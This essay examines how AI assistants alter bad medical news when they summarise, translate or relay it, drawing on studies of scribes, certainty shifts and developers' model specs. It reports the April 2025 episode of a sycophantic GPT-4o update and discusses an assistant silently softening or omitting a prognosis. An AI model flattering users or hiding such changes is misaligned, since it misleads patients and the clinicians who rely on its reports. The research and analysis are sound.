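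Relaying is closest to interpreting. The agent speaks to the recipient when the sender isn't there, and it may also answer questions. The sender and recipient may each have an agent. An oncologist's assistant could soften a letter and the patient's assistant could then shorten it, so that the oncologist and the patient read different versions. Even if each assistant made only a small change that its own user would accept, the patient could wrongly conclude that the cancer is curable.

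### AI note-taking and interpreters' errors

Some hospitals already use ambient scribes, AI tools that record a consultation and summarise it in a draft clinical note. When an interpreter takes part, the recording contains both the original words and the interpreter's version, and the software has to select which to use.

Rabotin, Aguilar and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes*, published in July. They wrote five primary care scenarios in English and Spanish, with 20 deliberate interpreter errors in the scripts. Three medical students, all native Spanish speakers, played the patient, clinician and interpreter. The researchers then played the recordings to two commercial scribes, one that explicitly supported Spanish (vendor A) and one that used GPT-4o (vendor B), and two reviewers checked the notes.

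Vendor A's notes contained 11 of the 20 errors (55%) and vendor B's contained 12 (60%). A difference of one error doesn't show that one product is better.

| Errors that reached the note | Vendor A | Vendor B |
|---|---|---|
| The interpreter left something out | 6 of 9 | 7 of 9 |
| The interpreter substituted something | 4 of 7 | 4 of 7 |
| The interpreter added something | 1 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| All errors in the patient's words | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
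| All errors in the clinician's words | 3 of 10 | 2 of 10 |

The scribes handled the clinician's words much better, probably in part because the clinician spoke English and the notes were in English. But vendor A's scribe sometimes recovered what a patient's relative had said in Spanish. For example, its note included a child's wheezing, which the interpreter had left out. Rabotin and colleagues examined only the finished notes, so they couldn't tell whether the scribes usually transcribed the Spanish wrongly or transcribed it correctly and then discarded it.

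Some errors changed form when the scribes recorded them. In one scenario, the doctor asked about black stools or bright red blood, but the interpreter asked only about the blood. The patient said no, and both scribes recorded that the patient denied both symptoms. Rabotin and colleagues counted this as carrying over the error. A stricter count excluding such cases gives 45% and 55%.

A scribe can also record the doctor's words correctly and still mislead the next reader. In one scripted error, which resembled the Tylenol mistake in the Californian clinic, the interpreter said four hours instead of six. Both scribes wrote six, so the researchers recorded no carry-over. But a patient in that position would go home with the wrong dosing instructions, and nobody reading the note would have a reason to check.

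This matters more for bad news than the headline percentages do. If an interpreter turned "There's nothing I can do about it" into a promise to do everything possible, a scribe that relied on the doctor's English would probably record that the patient knew the tumor was inoperable, and clinicians who read the note would believe it. The study didn't include a case like this, so this is an inference from how the scribes treated the clinician's words.

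The researchers chose the 20 errors, so 55% and 60% aren't estimates of how often this happens in clinics. They used recorded playback in one language pair and tested the products in August 2025, and the vendors may have changed them since. The study still shows that a note can hide an interpreter's change as well as repeat one.

*From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation*, a 2026 review of how scribes work, also warns that a draft may keep an earlier statement after someone has corrected it. An interpreter who softens a sentence and then admits it, as the codes require, could still find the softened version in the note. Clinicians should check the draft for this, and after a conversation about prognosis they could add the patient's own-words account of what they were told.

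### What models do to certainty

Researchers have measured how AI rewriting changes certainty more carefully than how it changes tone or severity. In the most relevant study, *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked five language models to rewrite 800 sentences from the findings sections of radiology reports, once as a paraphrase and once in simple language for a patient. They chose half of the sentences for containing a hedge such as "suggests". They also tested the models on 397 sentences from scientific papers.

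Another model, GPT-5.4 mini, then judged whether the original or the rewrite expressed more certainty, without knowing which was which. It judged each pair twice, once in each order. To check the judge, the researchers had 129 people rate some of the same kinds of pairs. People agreed with each other only weakly, but the model's ratings correlated more strongly with the average human rating (0.47) than a typical individual's did (0.34).

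The patient-friendly versions changed the degree of certainty in 12.5% to 26.8% of sentences, depending on the model. Plain paraphrases changed it more often, in 24.3% to 38.3%. In one case, a radiologist had given chronic lung disease as one possible explanation for an unusual space behind the breastbone, but a model's paraphrase stated that the disease was the cause.

Most of the changes made sentences more certain. On the medical sentences, four of the five models made a sentence firmer 1.5 to 3 times as often as they made one more tentative, while Llama 3.3 more often made sentences more tentative. Using a larger model did not reliably prevent these changes. Claude Opus 4.7 changed the certainty in 27.4% of its medical paraphrases, and the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in 29.1%.

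Repeated rewriting made this worse. Belem and colleagues had each model paraphrase its own output five times. Claude Haiku 4.5 had made 20% of the medical sentences firmer after the first round and 40% after the fifth. A doctor's dictation could go through several such rewrites, becoming a note, a letter, a summary on the patient's phone and a message to a relative. The study used the same model for every round, though, and a real chain would probably mix several.

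Results for whole radiology reports were much better, with changes in only 2% to 5% of sentences. Belem and colleagues call this initial evidence because they hadn't checked that measure against people's judgements as thoroughly. The figure also covers only the sentences that they could match between the two versions, so it leaves out any that the model dropped, which may be the most serious changes in a summary of bad news.

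Summaries of research can also claim too much. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025) found that summaries by six of ten models were significantly more likely than the original texts to contain generalised conclusions. GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 2 were about 2.6 times as likely to do this with abstracts, while Claude models had among the lowest rates. The most common change was replacing a finding that included numbers with a general statement. For example, "The drug shrank tumors in 30% of patients" might become "the drug shrinks tumors", which would give a patient much more hope.

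These findings don't show that AI softens bad news, because added certainty can make news sound better or worse, depending on what the doctor was unsure about. Changing "more treatment probably won't help" to "more treatment won't help" removes a small chance of benefit, while changing "chemotherapy may give you more time" to "chemotherapy will give you more time" turns a possibility into a promise. A patient could easily get both changes in the same summary.

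Neither study measured severity or tone. Belem and colleagues mention 2025 research by Perez and colleagues that tracked sentiment through repeated rewriting. Sentiment is closer to tone, but a message with more negative sentiment can still be less severe. "This is devastating news, but it may be treatable" is full of negative feeling and is still milder than "It is incurable." The experiment suggested for interpreting apps would also work here, and it would be easier with letters because nobody would need to record speech.

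Instructions help to some extent. Belem and colleagues told the models to preserve meaning, add nothing unsupported and keep the original level of certainty. For the scientific sentences, this cut the share of paraphrases that changed the level of certainty from 50.6% to 40.1%. The remaining errors overstated and understated certainty about equally often, whereas before they had more often overstated it. This would be an improvement on average for a hospital, but if its letters were altered at the same rate, two patients in five would still be given a changed level of certainty.

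### Whether training to please is a cause

If chat models do soften bad news, training on people's ratings is an obvious possible cause, and there is good evidence that training for approval can go wrong in conversation. *SpecEval* (2025), a study of whether models follow their developers' published rules, recounts how an update in April 2025 made GPT-4o excessively sycophantic, or too eager to flatter and agree. OpenAI said that an additional reward signal, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had contributed.

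That episode wasn't about summaries, so it doesn't show that GPT-4o also softened medical letters. Belem and colleagues suggest that training might instead favour answers that sound fluent and decisive over answers that keep the original doubt. They cite 2024 research by Zhou and colleagues in which models favoured confident wording after such training, and in which the human ratings used for training penalised expressions of uncertainty. But they note that this research didn't look at rewriting, so it doesn't establish the cause of what they found.

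If both effects are real, they could change a prognosis in opposite directions. A preference for decisive wording would turn "probably won't help" into "won't help", while a tendency to please would turn it into "might still help". Researchers could test this by giving the same letters to a model before and after it was trained on ratings.

Ratings have another weakness when the news is bad. Patients can't mark a summary down for omitting a fact they don't know about. An oncologist may like a gentler draft, but the patient has to understand it. A misled patient may rate the summary highly, much as patients in the Californian clinic were just as satisfied with the less accurate interpreters.

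### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models to do

Two leading developers publish long descriptions of how they want their models to behave, and both admit that the models don't always behave that way.

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* ranks OpenAI's own fixed rules first, then the instructions of the developer who built the product, then those of the user. Third parties aren't in this ranking, but under the spec a model should consider their likely goals and preferences when it interprets an instruction. When it acts as an agent, it should also choose approaches that cause little disruption to users and non-users.

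An assistant must also stay within the scope it has agreed with the user. OpenAI gives the example of a user who is having difficulty with a colleague. The assistant may suggest what to say, but it must never message the colleague on its own initiative. By the same rule, if an oncologist's letter seems too vague, the assistant can tell the oncologist but can't contact the patient to fill in the rest. OpenAI also says the assistant should take care with side effects such as sending an email, because an email is hard to take back.

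OpenAI prohibits agents from engaging in high-risk activities, including deception, unless applicable instructions explicitly authorise them. This exception is a concern for people who receive messages from agents, because it is unclear how far a user could authorise an agent to mislead them. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that the rule "Do not lie" was a user-level default in the February 2025 version of the Model Spec. Explicit instructions can override defaults at that level.

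When local law forces a model to leave something out, OpenAI wants each answer to state what type of information is missing and why, without revealing the information itself. This rule also suits summaries well. An assistant that has held back a prognosis could say, "I've left out the part about how long people usually live."

OpenAI has updated the document twice since October, in December 2025 and on August 18, 2026. The changes described in the company's *Model Release Notes* mostly concern teenagers, false premises in users' questions and a new section on being clear about capabilities and limits. None of the described changes would alter the rules above, though each update also included smaller edits.

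Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* covers cases where its model Claude translates for someone. That person is a *principal*, Anthropic's term for someone whose instructions Claude acts on, and the other party to the conversation is not. Claude should still care about the other party's wellbeing. Anthropic gives the example of a negotiation, in which Claude should be honest and considerate towards the other side without representing their interests.

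If a patient uses Claude to translate at an appointment, Claude may take her side, for instance by helping her prepare questions, which an interpreter bound to both parties wouldn't do. But it must not tell the oncologist that she agreed to chemotherapy when she only asked about it.

*The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, by thezvi, quotes a passage in which Anthropic holds Claude to a standard of honesty "substantially higher" than the one in many ordinary views of ethics. The passage contrasts this standard with the white lies that many people think are fine. It therefore seems to rule out telling a patient "I'm sure the treatment will work" to cheer her up.

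Businesses that build on Claude can restrict what it discusses. Anthropic thinks Claude should simply follow an instruction not to discuss emotionally difficult topics, even when someone asks about them. A clinic might reasonably give its appointment assistant that instruction. If the assistant openly declines to discuss a prognosis, the patient can still ask the doctor, but a summary of the doctor's letter that left out the prognosis without saying so would give the patient no reason to ask.

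### An invented example: one letter and three requests

None of these rules is specifically about bad news, so it helps to try them on a case. Suppose that an oncologist has written this to a patient:

> The scan shows that the cancer has spread to your liver. I'm afraid we can't cure it. Chemotherapy may slow it down, but it won't remove it. Most people in your situation live for between six and eighteen months. Please ring the clinic this week so that we can talk about what you would like to do.

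If the oncologist wants a gentler message, the assistant can add a warmer opening, break the news over more sentences, explain that "spread" doesn't mean the patient did anything wrong, and put the offer to talk nearer the top. It must still tell the patient that the cancer has spread, that it is incurable, that chemotherapy may slow it but won't remove it, and that they should ring this week.

The survival estimate is different because the oncologist may prefer to give it in person, as many doctors do, and can remove it from the letter. The assistant should then check that the rest of the letter doesn't suggest the patient will live longer than the oncologist expects.

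A poor rewrite might read, "Your scan shows some changes in your liver, and chemotherapy may help." Each word could be defended as accurate, but the patient would probably expect a cure. If the oncologist doesn't want to put the news in writing, a better letter would ask the patient to come in to discuss the scan, which gives them less information than the poor rewrite but doesn't mislead them.

An AI assistant that helps an oncologist word a letter to a patient has to tell the oncologist about anything it removed, weakened or made up. When it tries to be gentle, it tends to add kind sentences like "there is a great deal we can do to keep you comfortable." That may be true, but only the oncologist knows what the clinic can offer. Accuracy alone doesn't require telling the patient that software helped with the wording, because the oncologist has approved the letter and is responsible for it.

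If the patient wants a short version, a fair one would be: "The cancer has spread to your liver, and your doctor can't cure it. Chemotherapy may slow it down. Ring the clinic this week." The assistant can drop "I'm afraid" and the detail about what chemotherapy won't do, since "can't cure it" covers that, but it has to keep "may". If the patient asks for a single sentence, the assistant should say that the cancer has spread and can't be cured.

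An AI system summarising a doctor's letter also must not attribute feelings to the doctor that aren't in the letter. "Your doctor is hopeful about chemotherapy" would be an addition, even if kindly meant.

A short summary has room for the estimate of six to eighteen months, and some patients would want it included. Others would not want to see it without warning, so the assistant can add, "The letter also gives an estimate of how long people in your situation usually live. Would you like to see it?" Leaving out the estimate without mentioning it would repeat, on a smaller scale, what the interpreter in Queensland did, because a patient who asks for a short summary has not asked to be spared bad news.

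A patient's son might ask an AI assistant to translate a doctor's letter for his mother, who doesn't read English, and to leave out "the part about dying". The assistant serves the son, and his mother can't check the translation. If it leaves out two sentences and the gap doesn't show, she will believe that she has read what her doctor wrote.

The assistant can still help the son by translating the whole letter, or by writing a note in his name that asks his mother to come with him to the clinic this week. It could also translate part of the letter under the heading "Extract: your doctor also wrote about what to expect", so that she can choose whether to ask for the rest. It might suggest that he ask her how much she wants to know, or that he leave the question to the oncologist if he finds it too hard.

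If a son asks an AI assistant to leave bad news out of a letter for his mother, the assistant shouldn't present the shortened version as the complete letter. The son may be right that his mother would rather not know, but the assistant can't tell, and relatives in the Sydney interviews often preferred secrecy when the patients wanted information.

The son can easily delete the heading, and no assistant could prevent that. But the decision to mislead her would then be his alone. Some relatives who ask for this probably haven't thought about what happens when the patient plans a trip for next year, and seeing the heading makes them think about it once.

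If the clinic runs the assistant instead, and the son writes to it with the same request, the assistant should treat what he says as information, not as instructions. It should tell him that it can't change his mother's letter, and it should also pass his concern on to the oncologist.

### How far the comparison with interpreters holds

Much of the example comes from interpreting, mainly the idea that changing a message does far less harm if the people concerned know about the change. But several features of interpreting are missing when an AI system handles a letter.

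A medical interpreter owes accuracy to both sides, while an assistant usually works for one. This difference weakens the comparison most when the assistant rewrites a sender's message, because the sender is free to decide what to write, and much less when it relays one. The AI translator Anthropic describes owes less loyalty to the other party but still has to be honest with them, and secretly softening a message is dishonest. A patient's own assistant may also serve her by putting things more simply than her doctor did, as long as she knows that the simpler words are the assistant's.

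Part of the case against softening was that nobody in the room could check the interpreter. When AI summarises a letter, software can keep the original beside the summary. A hospital could have a nurse compare 200 letters with their AI summaries and mark every change, without the recordings and hired translators that studies of interpreters need.

Access to the original letter protects an individual patient less than it protects the system as a whole. People ask for summaries because the original is long, technical, in a language they can't read or too upsetting to read, so the patients who most need to check it are the least likely to. They also have to suspect that something is missing before they will look for it. Linking each sentence of the summary to the matching sentence of the letter would help patients catch wrong statements, but omitted information would have no link, so the software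 would also need to list what it left out.

An AI system can also repeat one bias across many conversations. Interpreters differ in how they soften or harden messages, so a patient who meets a second interpreter may hear a fuller version. If one model writes all of a hospital's summaries, a patient's second summary will probably have the same bias as the first.

In the medical paraphrases studied by Belem and colleagues, Claude Haiku 4.5 made 19.9% of sentences firmer and 9.2% more tentative. The figures for letters would differ, because the researchers deliberately chose many hedged sentences, but a similar imbalance towards firmer wording could change what thousands of patients expect without any summary looking obviously wrong.

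A shared bias is easier to find and correct, though. A developer who discovers that a model drops "may" from prognoses can fix it for everyone at once, whereas retraining a country's interpreters would take much longer. The next update could also make the problem worse for everyone, so hospitals would need to repeat their checks whenever the model changed, but a vendor may not tell them about the change.

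### Patients who choose a gentler version

Strictness about facts can look paternalistic. Patients are entitled to decide how they hear about their own illness, and many people ask a friend to read a letter first and tell them only whether they need to do anything. If a patient asks an assistant to be gentle and leave out the numbers, it seems wrong for the assistant to insist on including them.

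That objection is correct, and it supports some changes that an interpreter would be wrong to make on their own initiative. A patient who asks not to hear a survival estimate isn't deceived when the assistant leaves it out, because they know it exists and can ask for it later. The example letter might then read, "The news is serious, and the clinic wants to talk to you this week about treatment. I've left out the details you asked me not to include."

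It is hard to know whether a patient has really chosen not to be told. Assistants learn about users in several ways, and only some of them involve a decision by the user. OpenAI says ChatGPT users can adjust the warmth of its answers in a personalisation menu. Someone who turned up the warmth while asking for recipes hasn't chosen to remain unaware that a cancer is incurable. A history of thumbs-up ratings for comforting answers is even weaker evidence of that choice.

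A patient's preference can also change. Someone who asked to be spared the numbers before a routine scan may want all of them once there is a decision to make. So the assistant should ask again when the news is of a different kind, without giving everything away in the question. Asking is easier before there is any news. For example, the assistant could ask a new patient, "If a letter contains an estimate of how long you might live, should I include it, leave it out, or ask you each time?"

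A patient can choose not to hear her prognosis, but an AI assistant shouldn't give her a false one, even if she asks for it. If she says, "Just tell me it's curable," when it isn't, the assistant can decline to discuss the outlook or talk about the next appointment. If it told her the illness was curable, she might repeat that to her family or rely on it when deciding about chemotherapy, and by then she may have forgotten that she asked to hear it.

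The doctor also needs to know that the patient chose to skip the prognosis. Otherwise, the patient may agree to months of chemotherapy believing it could cure them, while the oncologist, having sent a clear letter, assumes they understand it can't. With the patient's permission, the assistant could send the clinic a note such as, "I asked for a summary without the prognosis, so please check what I know before we discuss treatment." If the patient refuses, the assistant should at least tell them that the part they skipped affects the treatment decision, and suggest asking the oncologist what the chemotherapy is meant to achieve before they agree to anything.
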